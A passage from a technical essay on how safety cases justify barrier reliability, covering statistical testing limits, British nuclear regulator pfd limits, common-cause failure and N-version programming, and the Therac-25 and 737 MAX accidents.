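Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini applied the Bayesian argument in the other paper. An assessor who begins with no strong opinion and sees n tests without a failure should expect only about an even chance of another n without one. (If all pfds seemed equally likely at first, the chance is (n + 1)/(2n + 1).) A year without a failure therefore gives little reason to expect 100,000 years without one. To expect that, the assessor would have to be almost certain of it before the tests began.

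Software may still be that reliable. Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield point out that programs on hundreds of aircraft have run for many years without a failure. But regulators have to decide on a new program before it has such a record, and an older program's record is only weak evidence about it.

### The British limits for software

Under ONR's rules for its inspectors in *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a dutyholder should generally not claim a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below about 0.3 for a computer-based system without a robust justification. A system with a pfd of 0.3 could fail on three demands in ten, so this gives it very little credit. ONR chose the figure so that anyone claiming a pfd of around 0.1 would clearly have to provide the justification.

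The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) considers 0.0001 the lowest probability of failure on demand (pfd) that can be justified for any single computer-based safety system, though it allows that better software engineering may one day support a lower figure. The limit for a particular system also depends on its safety class, with class 1 the most important to safety.

| Safety class | pfd that ONR will normally accept at first | Lowest pfd with a stronger case |
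|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

These figures are cautious, which for ONR means 95% to 99% confidence. A model of the whole plant's risk normally uses best estimates instead, at 50% confidence, and about 7,000 tests would then be enough to support a pfd of 0.0001. An assessor who treats a pfd from such a model as a cautious figure overstates the barrier's reliability. ONR also limits what dutyholders can claim for several weak systems together.

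The limits apply to a single system however many tests it passes, because the number of tests is only one source of doubt. In a programme of 460,515 tests, a slightly unrealistic demand profile or an occasional mistake by the oracle could easily matter more than the number of tests.

To claim less than 0.3, the dutyholder needs a case with two "legs". The first is production excellence, showing that the developers followed suitable standards, managed quality properly and tested every function. The second is independent confidence building, in which people independent of the supplier examine the finished product. They may analyse the source code, check the development records and run statistical tests. ONR highly recommends statistical testing but wants the case for software to rest mainly on engineering evidence. If one leg is strong, ONR may expect less of the other, but both are still required.

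When the first leg has a gap, the dutyholder has to take a compensating measure aimed at that gap. If the supplier did too little testing, for example, the dutyholder might commission more. It can't then also count that work as independent confidence building. In its assessment of the UK HPR1000, a Chinese reactor design for Britain, ONR recorded that the company behind the design had found significant shortfalls in the production excellence of its class 1 computer platform and had drawn up a programme of work to address them.

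Faults found in the second leg weaken the argument made in the first. If independent checkers find many, ONR expects the dutyholder to correct each one, review the production process for similar mistakes, and then repeat enough of the independent checks on the corrected system. This is sensible because a product in which checkers have found many faults probably contains some that they missed.

AREVA NP & EDF's *I&C tools, development process and substantiation* (2012) sets out a plan for such a case for the British version of the EPR reactor. The class 1 protection system had a claimed probability of failure on demand of 0.0001. To support this, the companies proposed analysing the source code, checking the tool that translates it into machine code, and running 50,000 statistical tests on the final version. If none of the tests failed, they would give slightly more than 99% confidence in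 the claimed figure.

For a class 2 system with a claimed pfd of 0.01, they judged that a full analysis of the software was not reasonably practicable because it would take many tens of person-years. They proposed instead to review key parts of the code and run 500 tests. The protection system for the EPR under construction at Hinkley Point C in Somerset was undergoing functional tests in Germany in March 2024. Testing plays a significant role in the safety justification, according to ONR (2024).

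### Sizewell B

British regulators worked out much of this approach on Sizewell B, which has two systems for shutting the reactor down in an emergency. A minister told Parliament that a computer-based primary system would protect against all faults, and a secondary system without computers would protect against the more likely ones (Hansard, 1989).

Littlewood and colleagues report that the station needed a pfd of 0.001 from the primary system and 0.0001 from the hard-wired secondary. The operator, Nuclear Electric, therefore made the stronger claim for the simpler technology. The primary system's figure covered only failures to shut the reactor down and keep it safe afterwards. Unnecessary shutdowns were a separate, less serious kind of failure with their own limit. Together the two figures give one failure in 10 million demands if the systems fail independently. ONR notes that the justification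 relied on the secondary system being simple hardware.

In a later answer (Hansard, *Sizewell B*), a minister said that the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's predecessor, would not consent to the operation of the primary system's software until Nuclear Electric had made an acceptable safety case. Making that case was difficult because the usual way to predict a safety system's reliability did not work for software. The inspectorate used what it called a special case procedure, which two of its inspectors describe in *Software-based protection for Sizewell B* (Hunns and Wainwright, 1992). The procedure required several kinds of evidence, including compliance with standards, a traceable link from each requirement to the design, tests of the system in the plant and a searching independent assessment of the final product.

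The assessment included dynamic testing, in which engineers feed simulated plant signals into a working system. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes a plan to test a representative set of the equipment in the second half of 1992, using a test harness from Rolls-Royce and Associates. Analysts also examined the program code without running it. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) covers that work.

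In an open letter, the British Computer Society's task force on safety-critical software argued that the program was too long and complex to be completely reliable, and suggested upgrading the secondary system, The Independent reported. The inspectorate did not think the letter raised any new safety issues, according to Hansard (1993). The task force was probably right about the software, but Nuclear Electric did not need complete reliability, since a pfd of 0.001 allows for one failure in 1,000 demands. The suggestion about the secondary system was more relevant, because the station relied on that system for most of the claimed reduction in risk.

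The inspectorate eventually gave its consent, and Sizewell B began generating electricity in 1995. Nobody had proved the figure of 0.001 as 4,603 perfect tests under ideal conditions would have. Littlewood and colleagues explain that the inspectorate did not yet consider dynamic testing reliable enough to settle the number, so it relied mostly on the engineering evidence. It therefore accepted 0.001 because it judged the claim modest enough for a system that so many people had examined in different ways.

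ONR still favours backing up a computer with a simpler system. It has praised the Rolls-Royce small modular reactor for having a hard-wired class 1 protection system alongside a class 2 reactor protection system, which it says reinforces up-to-date good practice in Britain.

### Aircraft and medical devices

Aviation regulators set much stricter numerical targets but do not ask anyone to show that software meets them. Under FAA guidance, the average probability per flight hour should be no more than about one in 100,000 for a major failure condition, one in 10 million for a hazardous one and one in a billion for a catastrophic one. Aircraft makers can use failure rates to calculate whether pumps, sensors and wiring meet these targets.

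Under DO-178C, the industry guideline for software, the development level depends on how severe a failure could be. Level A, for software that could cause a catastrophe, has the most objectives. For example, the developer must show that the tests exercise every decision in the program and that each condition within a decision can change that decision's outcome. Meeting the objectives does not justify claiming a particular failure rate.

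Setting development requirements by level avoids claiming a number that no test could support, but nobody knows how much reliability each level adds. Littlewood and colleagues think that the effect of relaxing the requirements for less critical software is generally unpredictable. The very good record of airliners suggests that the most demanding level works well in practice, but it does not show how much of that record is due to the level and how much to experienced manufacturers, backup systems and pilots. An assessor should therefore not convert "level A" into a probability of failure on demand (pfd) for use in a risk calculation.

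Under ISO 14971, each medical device maker sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and there is no universal numerical target. The standard uses the term "risk control" for a barrier or other measure that reduces a risk. For every risk control, the maker must separately verify that it has implemented the control and that the control is effective, and must record both results in the risk management file.

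The maker could verify the clamp's implementation by inspecting tubing from the production line to confirm that every set has a clamp with the right spring. To verify effectiveness, it would have to show that the clamp stops the drug when someone pulls the tubing out, which may require tests with users. A clamp that is present in every set but closes too slowly would pass the implementation check but fail the effectiveness check. The Nimrod's safety case included a fire suppression system that the aircraft did not have, so that barrier would have failed the implementation check.

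Neither check necessarily produces a pfd. A maker could satisfy the standard with 30 successful trials, which by the rule of three would support a claimed pfd no lower than about 0.1. An assessor who wants to use the clamp to lower a risk rating still has to ask how many trials there were.

IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, requires manufacturers to assume that a program will fail when they decide how rigorously to develop it. They can choose a less rigorous class if something outside the program, such as a mechanical clamp, would keep the risk from that failure acceptable.

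### Barriers that fail between tests

A barrier that passed every test when new can wear out and develop a latent, or hidden, failure. Engineers call a periodic check for such failures a proof test. Littlewood and colleagues mention a typical interval of two or three months for nuclear protection system hardware.

The interval between tests largely determines the pfd. Suppose hidden failures occur at a constant rate λ, and each proof test restores the barrier to working order. At a time t after a test, the probability that the barrier has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. It rises steadily from zero just after a test to λT just before the next one, where T is the interval. If a demand is equally likely at any time, the average is halfway between the two:

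average pfd ≈ λT / 2

A shut-off valve that develops a hidden failure about once in 100 years has a λ of 0.01 a year. If it is tested every year, its average pfd is 0.01 × 1 / 2, or 0.005. If the operator claims a pfd of 0.01, that leaves a comfortable margin.

Suppose the maintenance team misses a test and checks the valve after two years instead of one. The pfd averaged over the two years is 0.01, which only just meets the claim. The first year was normal, so all the extra risk falls in the second, when the pfd climbs from 0.01 to 0.02 and averages 0.015. Throughout that second year the pfd is higher than the operator claims, although the valve may be in perfect working order. An assessor rating the risk 20 months after the last test should use a pfd of about 0.017 (one failure in 60 demands) or have the valve tested first.

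Testing a barrier more often is not always better, because each test may take it out of service for a while and the tester may forget to reconnect something.

The formula also assumes that the test finds every hidden failure. Suppose the annual test finds only 90% of them, perhaps because the technician checks that the valve moves but not that it seals. The failures that the test can find contribute 0.0045 to the average pfd. The rest occur at a rate of 0.001 a year but stay hidden until the operator replaces the valve. If that happens after 20 years, they contribute 0.001 × 20 / 2, or 0.01. The total is 0.0145, nearly three times the figure for a perfect test, even if the technician tests the valve every year.

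Some equipment checks itself continuously, which shortens the test interval for the faults it can detect. For any other fault, ONR tells inspectors to treat the failure as present until the next test that would reveal it. Inspectors should also reject any claim that self-checking finds 100% of faults.

Proof tests are much less useful for finding software design faults, because these do not develop with age. A fault is present from the day the program goes into service, or from the update that introduced it, and causes a failure whenever the program receives an input that triggers it. An annual test that uses the same few inputs could pass for 20 years without revealing the fault.

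## Whether several barriers can fail together

Suppose the pump's clamp and its door alarm each fail on one demand in 100. Both will fail together on only one demand in 10,000 if the alarm is no more likely to fail when the clamp does. But a bent door latch might disable both, which would make joint failure more likely. Multiplying the failure rates without accounting for shared causes is probably the most common way to claim too much for a set of barriers. Each rate can be correct on its own, so testing the barriers one at a time won't reveal the mistake.

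### The beta factor

Engineers call the failure of several barriers from one shared cause a common-cause failure. The simplest way to allow for it is the beta-factor model. Take two identical shut-off valves, either of which can stop a flow, and call the pfd of each valve Q. The model assumes that a fraction β of each valve's failures come from causes that disable both valves, and that the rest are independent. The probability that both fail is then:

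βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

If Q is 0.01 and β is 5%, this comes to 0.0005 + 0.00009, or about 0.0006. Two independent valves would have a combined pfd of 0.0001, so a 5% share of common-cause failures makes the pair about six times as likely to fail.

| Arrangement | Combined pfd if independent | Combined pfd if β is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Two valves, each with a pfd of 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00059 |
| Three valves, each with a pfd of 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.00050 |
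| Two valves, each with a pfd of 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000051 |

A third valve hardly helps, because the shared causes disable it too. Halving β would help more, reducing the pair's pfd to about 0.00035. As the valves improve, the error from assuming independence grows from a factor of six to a factor of about 50 (third row). The figure for three valves is only a rough guide, because IGEM, the British gas engineers' institution, points out that the basic model applies to simple pairs in which either channel alone is enough.

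β is hard to estimate. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, derived values for the petroleum industry from operating experience, along with checklists for particular equipment. A short series of tests is much less informative. Suppose each valve fails once in 100 demands and an operator tests the two together 1,000 times. The chance of never seeing both fail at once is about 90% if they are independent and 55% if β is 5%. To be 95% confident that β is below 5%, the operator would need records of about 59 failures of one valve, with the other working every time, which would take about 5,900 demands.

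Barriers can also fail together without sharing a part or suffering the same event, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose 10% of demands are hard, and two barriers each fail on 10% of the hard demands and never on easy ones. Each barrier has a pfd of 0.01. Both fail on 1% of hard demands, so their combined pfd is 0.001, ten times the product of their separate pfds. In general, the combined pfd is the square of the individual pfd plus the variance of the failure probability from one demand to another. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) develops a probability theory of such coincident software errors.

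### Redundancy, diversity and separation

Designers have three main ways to stop one problem from defeating every barrier. The definitions below follow ONR's *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023), which calls separation "segregation".

| Approach | What it protects against | What the safety case needs to show |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy: more barriers than the job needs | Random failures, such as one broken spring | Each barrier can do the job alone, and no single failure disables them all |
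| Diversity: barriers that do the same job in different ways | Shared faults in design, manufacture or maintenance | The differences affect the likely shared causes, and the barriers do not contain the same critical part under different brand names |
| Separation: distance or a wall between barriers | Local events, such as a fire or a leak | The barriers, their cables and their supplies are apart in the plant as built |

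Redundancy, diversity and physical separation can't replace one another. One fire can destroy two emergency generators of different makes if they share a room, and a fire wall between identical generators won't protect them from a bad batch of fuel. ONR tells inspectors to look for shared services such as power and cooling water, shared surroundings and shared characteristics. Extra equipment can also create hazards. For example, adding pressure-relief valves makes it more likely that one will open when it shouldn't.

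In *Safety systems* (2024), the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) bases the evidence it wants on the combined probability of failure on demand (pfd) that the plant needs. Between 0.01 and 0.0001, inspectors expect at least two redundant ways of doing the job, with a chance of common-cause failure that is small compared with the claimed pfd. Between 0.0001 and 0.000001, they also expect diversity and a detailed common-cause analysis. Below 0.000001, independence is so difficult to demonstrate that ONR would rather designers removed the need for such a reliable system. Without diversity, the lowest pfd that can normally be claimed is 0.0001.

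A barrier must also be independent of the fault it guards against. If the barrier is part of a control system that can start an accident, one failure may both start the accident and disable the barrier. ONR allows no credit for the barrier in that case unless the licensee shows that its connection to the control system cannot stop it working.

Analysts can miss a barrier when they include its failure in the definition of the hazard. For example, an analyst might define a hazard as a worker entering a radioactive room after the radiation monitor has failed to give a warning. The monitor's failure is then counted only in the estimate of how often the hazard occurs, and nobody checks whether the monitor shares a power supply with the other alarms. ONR would start from a worker trying to enter and count the monitor as a barrier. It advises treating a feature as a barrier when in doubt, because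 the analyst must then look for anything the feature has in common with the other barriers.

### Programs written independently

Redundant copies of a program contain the same faults, so software needs some form of diversity. In the 1970s, Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles helped develop one form, N-version programming. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. Predictions of very high reliability depended on the programs failing independently.

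Nancy Leveson, later a critic of safety cases, and John Knight of the University of Virginia tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at two universities to write 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a well-tested reference program.

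Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently. That excess was about 100 standard deviations, so chance is not a plausible explanation. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some students had made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is untrue when a computer rounds its results. Others forgot one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that apparently different errors could also make programs fail on the same inputs, and thought that minor changes in working conditions would do little to prevent this.

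Avizienis and several of his former students objected that the programmers had followed no prescribed method and that 200 tests were too few. They cited their own later experiment, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs had failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though they acknowledged that the UCLA inputs may have been unusually hard. They also argued that the right test is whether programs fail on the same inputs, not how many faults are identical. The UCLA team had not published results for such a test. Its 64-page specification had also fixed much of the design in advance, leaving less room for diversity.

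Knight and Leveson have the better argument on independence. They report that a NASA-led team reached the same conclusion with 20 programs. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues say that 60 programmers from four universities developed those programs. The critics may still be right that a stricter method would reduce joint failures. The original experiment covered one small problem, and Knight and Leveson explicitly declined to generalise from it.

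Diversity can still reduce failures. In the same experiment, groups of three programs failed about 40 times per million inputs on average, compared with about 700 for single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed about once per million. Voting therefore cut failures roughly 17-fold, but anyone who had multiplied the probabilities would have underestimated the remaining failures by a factor of about 40. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, also concluded that several diverse programs were significantly better than one good one, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, reported that experiments had confirmed an advantage "on average".

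AI coding tools have made such experiments much easier to run. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 48 AI-written programs in three programming languages. It found 429 joint failures per million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than two-thirds of the groups never failed, while the rest failed about 416 times on average and never more than 419 times. This suggests that voting removed nearly all the isolated mistakes and left one set of shared ones. Many programs had calculated the circle passing through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them, which is not always the same circle.

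Changing the programming language did not solve the problem of programs failing together, and changing the AI model helped only partly. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared programs from 12 models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, about 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of that expected gain.

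### What nuclear regulators allow

ONR, the British nuclear regulator, expects dutyholders to claim a combined probability of failure on demand no lower than about 0.1 when several low-integrity, computer-based safety-related systems, such as ordinary control systems, all act in the same fault sequence.

Suppose three such systems each have a claimed pfd of 0.3, the lowest ONR generally allows without a robust justification. Multiplying the three gives a combined pfd of 0.027. If the original fault occurs once in ten years, the reactor's protection system would have to act about once in 370 years. Under ONR's limit, the dutyholder has to assume once in 100 years instead.

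ONR's reason is that several small credits can combine into a large one, even though it is hard to tell whether the same software fault could defeat all the systems. The large credit also makes demands on the protection system look rarer, which may justify putting that system in a lower safety class and building it less rigorously. A dutyholder who wants to claim more than 0.1 may have to treat each control system as a safety system and justify its software accordingly. ONR also warns that when a plant has many weak systems, people can easily forget that each one matters to safety, or leave one out of service when it might be needed.

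For systems that must be more reliable, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) considers it an open question whether anyone can show that two complex computer systems fail independently. If a plant needs a combined probability of failure on demand below 0.0001, ONR therefore expects a simple hardware system as the backup, like the one at Sizewell B. It may accept two diverse computer systems, but only after a special case-by-case review.

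Such caution can be excessive. Models of a plant's overall risk often assume that a software failure disables every redundant channel using that software at once, which amounts to a β of 100%. This assumption can make software failures dominate the results and hide other risks. A review by the ATLAS Consortium for ONR found too little guidance on when a less pessimistic assumption would be justified.

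The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a broader checklist for defence in depth, the practice of providing several layers of protection so that safety does not depend on one. NRC's *Significance Determination Process Using Qualitative Criteria* uses seven considerations to judge how far a problem at a plant has weakened those layers:

1. Keep a reasonable balance between preventing disturbances, preventing core damage, containing radioactive material and preparing for emergencies.
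2. Avoid relying too heavily on inspections, procedures or other programmes to compensate for weakened equipment.
3. Match redundancy, independence and diversity to how often the system must act, how serious a failure would be and how uncertain the estimates are.
4. Keep adequate defences against common-cause failures.
5. Maintain several barriers to the release of radioactive material, such as the fuel cladding, the cooling circuit and the containment building.
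6. Keep sufficient defences against human error.
7. Continue to meet the intent of the plant's design criteria.

The NRC accepts that complete independence may be impossible. For example, when a steam generator tube breaks, radioactive water leaves the cooling circuit by a route that can also bypass the containment building. The checklist is good for finding dependencies like this, but it doesn't provide a way to turn them into a limit on the claimed probability of failure on demand.

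### Lighter requirements for independent designs

Aviation and medical device standards reward independence by letting developers follow less demanding rules, without multiplying any failure probabilities.

Two aircraft guidelines from the engineering body SAE International, ARP4754B and ARP4761A, cover how to assign development assurance levels, with A the most demanding. A function whose failure alone could be catastrophic needs level A. If a catastrophe would require two independent functions to fail, the developer can put one at level A and the other as low as level C, or both at level B. A function can have the lower level only if its own failure would not be serious enough to require a higher one. Dividing the design into more functions does not allow further reductions.

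The developer has to show that the two functions have different requirements, so that one wrong requirement cannot cause errors in both. The developer must also examine whether their designs share faults. Wheel brakes and reverse thrust slow an aircraft in different ways, but one faulty sensor can disable both if they rely on it to detect that the aircraft has landed. The safety assessment also has to consider which systems are in the same area of the aircraft, and events such as a burst tyre that could damage several of them.

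IEC 62304 puts medical device software in class C if its failure could lead to death or serious injury, class B if it could lead to a lesser injury, and class A if it could not create an unacceptable risk. A program that could set a fatal flow rate in a pump would normally be class C. If a mechanical limiter outside the software kept the flow low enough to cause at most a minor injury, the program could be class B, and the manufacturer would no longer need to document a detailed design for each software unit.

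The limiter justifies this reduction only if it works when the program fails, so its setting cannot depend on that program. Wrongly judging the limiter independent would be serious, because the device would lack a barrier that everyone was relying on and its software would also have been checked less.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by the Canadian company AECL. Leveson's *The Therac-25* recounts how it gave six people massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries. The machine could produce a very powerful beam, and a rotating turntable had to put the right equipment in the beam's path to spread or measure it. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the beam could reach the patient at a dangerous intensity.

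On the Therac-20, the predecessor of the Therac-25, the computer was mostly a convenience, and the hardware could work safely without it. Electromechanical interlocks prevented the beam from coming on when the equipment was in the wrong position. In the Therac-25, software checks replaced many of these interlocks, according to BTW Media. Three switches reported the turntable's position to the computer, which both moved the turntable and checked its position. The machine still had a hardware interlock system that could cut the power, but according to *Therac-25 software development and design*, the computer monitored that system and controlled whether a treatment was prevented or paused.

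Suppose a program set up the beam wrongly once in 10,000 treatments, and an independent interlock failed on one in 1,000 of those occasions. An overdose would then occur once in 10 million treatments. If the fault in the program also disabled the interlock, an overdose would occur once in 10,000 treatments. These invented numbers show how much protection a machine can lose when a check moves into the program it is meant to guard against.

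AECL's 1983 safety analysis gave the event "computer selects wrong mode" a probability of four in a billion. If this meant four failures per billion treatments, supporting it with 95% confidence would take about 750 million treatments without such a failure. Eleven hospitals each giving 30 treatments a day, 250 days a year, would need about 9,000 years to give that many.

The analysts do not seem to have had evidence of that kind. They assumed that the program had no design faults, partly because much of the code came from earlier machines that had run for years without detected errors. The probability therefore seems to have covered only random computer errors, such as those from electrical noise. *The Therac-25 Incidents* notes that the analysis left out the software, which had nearly all the responsibility for safety.

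The older machines' record was also weaker evidence than it looked, because it reflected the software and the hardware interlocks together. After the accidents, a physicist found that the Therac-20 had one of the same software faults, but there it only blew fuses, because the hardware stopped the beam.

AECL's later analysis used a rate of one in 10,000 per hour for software failures, which is 25,000 times the earlier figure if that figure was also hourly. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* criticises the use of one rate for every kind of software failure, comparing it to giving every possible fault in a car the same probability. But the later analysis handled dependence much better, because the analysts gave no credit for software meant to limit the harm if software had started the problem.

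A consultant inspected the code and could not establish high confidence in the parts that controlled beam scanning and energy selection. AECL added interlocks for both functions, independent of the computer. According to Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, it also fitted a hardware circuit that stopped the beam after one pulse if it detected an unsafe level of radiation, which protected against a wide range of software and hardware faults.

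Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed that software often controlled the hardware backups that machines still had. An assessor who finds a "hardware interlock" in a safety case therefore has to check whether software controls it.

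## People as barriers

When the pump's door alarm sounds, a nurse has to hear it, understand it and shut the line by hand to stop free flow. A maker that claims the alarm as a barrier is relying on the nurse too, so it needs evidence that nurses will respond this way as well as evidence that the alarm will sound.

| What the maker has to show | What it means for the nurse |
|---|---|
| A clear cue | The alarm sounds unlike the pump's other alarms and carries to the corridor |
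| Enough time | The nurse can reach the line before a dangerous amount of the drug runs in |
| A known procedure | The instructions are to shut the line first and look at the pump afterwards |
| Training | Temporary staff have practised it too |
| Means to act | There is a hand clamp within reach, and it works with gloves on |
| No distraction from the same event | Opening the door does not set off four other alarms |

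The last condition is easy to forget. The event that requires a person to act may also make that person less able to respond, which is the human form of a common-cause failure.

The FAA's current guidance on aircraft systems, *AC 25.1309-1B*, sets out similar checks. An aircraft maker that relies on the crew to act should verify that the system gives the indication the crew needs in all the relevant conditions, that they will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond correctly and in time. The maker can take credit for the crew's action only if it needs no exceptional skill or strength and does not interfere with their other safety tasks.

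The FAA does not think anyone can usefully calculate the probability of crew error. If a crew action passes the checks, the analysis may assume the crew will take it. Credit for a crew is therefore close to all or nothing, and a wrong judgement about the pilots can remove the whole barrier.

### The claim about the 737 MAX's pilots

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was flying at a high angle of attack (a steep angle to the oncoming air). To counter this, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigators, the NTSB, a high reading from one angle-of-attack sensor was enough to trigger the original version when the pilots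 were flying by hand with the flaps up. Pilots could stop or reverse it with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS started again five seconds later if the high reading continued.

Boeing classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard because it expected pilots to notice the trim wheel turning, the change in flight path or the heavier controls. It assumed they would then counter the stabiliser's movement with the control column or the trim switches. If the movement continued, it expected them to recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the existing procedure, which includes cutting off the electric trim.

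Boeing claimed the pilots as a barrier, and the rating depended on that claim. Under the FAA's rules, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and a faulty sensor is a single failure. If Boeing had not counted on the pilots, it would probably have had to design MCAS differently.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel of aviation authorities, explains that under test-flight guidance, pilots are often told to allow one second to recognise a malfunction and three more before reacting. Manufacturers seem to have turned this into a prediction that airline pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing thought pilots could easily overcome.

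The panel found no studies to support the four seconds. The three-second reaction time went back at least to 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A test pilot also knows which malfunction is coming and how to respond. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer times, even for events they expected. But manufacturers could use the usual figure without justifying it, because they had to justify their assumption only if they allowed less than one second for recognition.

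### What Boeing tested

Boeing put pilots in a simulator where its engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it. The pilots felt the controls get heavier and saw the nose drop and the trim wheel turn. The engineers did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause this movement, so the pilots did not get the false stall warning, in which the control column shakes, or the alerts that the captain's and first officer's speed and altitude readings disagreed.

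Accounts of the other tests differ. Boeing told the NTSB that pilots had assessed a runaway up to the full movement MCAS could command. The Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had considered only a three-second activation, of up to 0.81 degrees, and not repeated ones, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). After Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, it had pilots assess the hazard again in a simulator and left the rating unchanged, the NTSB reports. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports a congressional finding that Boeing did not repeat its safety assessments for the new version. These accounts may refer to different work. None of them describes a test with the full set of alerts.

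Boeing also had evidence against the four-second assumption. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and found the condition "catastrophic". According to a CBS News report on the congressional investigation, six internal reports mentioned the result over several years, but the FAA never heard of it. One slow response is not enough to estimate a failure rate, but it came from a professional test pilot and was the kind of rebutting defeater that should have led Boeing to reopen the argument.

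### The two accidents

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Its left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column started shaking during take-off, and the speed and altitude readings disagreed. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. They brought it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. Later, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few.

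A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. They cut off the electric trim and landed safely, but ThePrint reports that they took three minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem and stop MCAS. That is 55 times the assumed four seconds. Someone who looked only at the outcome might have counted the flight as evidence that the barrier worked.

Both crews took about eight seconds to make even their first response, according to NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*. At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabiliser would have moved almost 2.2 degrees by then, twice as far as Boeing's timing allowed.

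After the crash, the FAA ordered a flight manual change that told pilots how to recognise the problem and to leave the electric trim off once they had cut it off, but this procedure was not enough to make the barrier reliable. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, a faulty reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling back on the controls. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the switches were on again. MCAS pushed the nose down five seconds later, and all 157 people on board died.

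The NTSB found that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing assumed, and that Boeing had not adequately considered how simultaneous alerts would affect them. According to AirlineRatings, Indonesia's investigators called the assumptions "incorrect and inconsistent with the FHA classification of Major". An FHA, or functional hazard assessment, is the analysis that sets this classification.

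According to FlightGlobal, US investigators later objected that the Ethiopian report on the second crash paid too little attention to the crew's inadequate responses. They may be right about the crew, but the claim still fails, because Boeing had relied on pilots to respond correctly and any mistakes they made were failures of that barrier.

### What has changed since

The FAA issued its current guidance in August 2024. If a crew may not recognise a failure or respond in time, the maker now has to work out the consequences and decide whether to change the task or the system. The maker also has to consider the errors that crews can reasonably be expected to make after a failure.

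Congress went further on timing in *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, which bars the FAA from certifying a new or modified airliner design unless the maker has used realistic response times, supported by tests, analysis or other technical validation. The rule takes effect only once the FAA has issued certain regulations. Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* reported that the agency aimed to revise its guidance on reaction times by the end of 2025. A separate provision requires most new airliner types to have an alerting system that helps the crew decide what to deal with first.

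The methods are being developed more slowly than the principles. GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), from an association of aircraft manufacturers, noted that there was still no guidance on how to validate assumptions about crews in a hazard assessment. GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* page lists a method for predicting crew errors, published in December 2024, and one for choosing representative pilots for tests, published a year later. The second method matters because a manufacturer that tests only its own test pilots learns little about how an ordinary crew would perform in difficult conditions.

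### Putting a number on human error

Nuclear analysts estimate the probability that an operator will fail, a practice called human reliability analysis. One widely used method is SPAR-H, which Gertman, Blackman and colleagues set out for the NRC in *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (2005). The analyst starts with a base error probability of 0.01 for diagnosing a problem or 0.001 for carrying out an action, then multiplies it by a factor for each of eight influences: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of controls and displays, fitness for duty, and how the organisation works.

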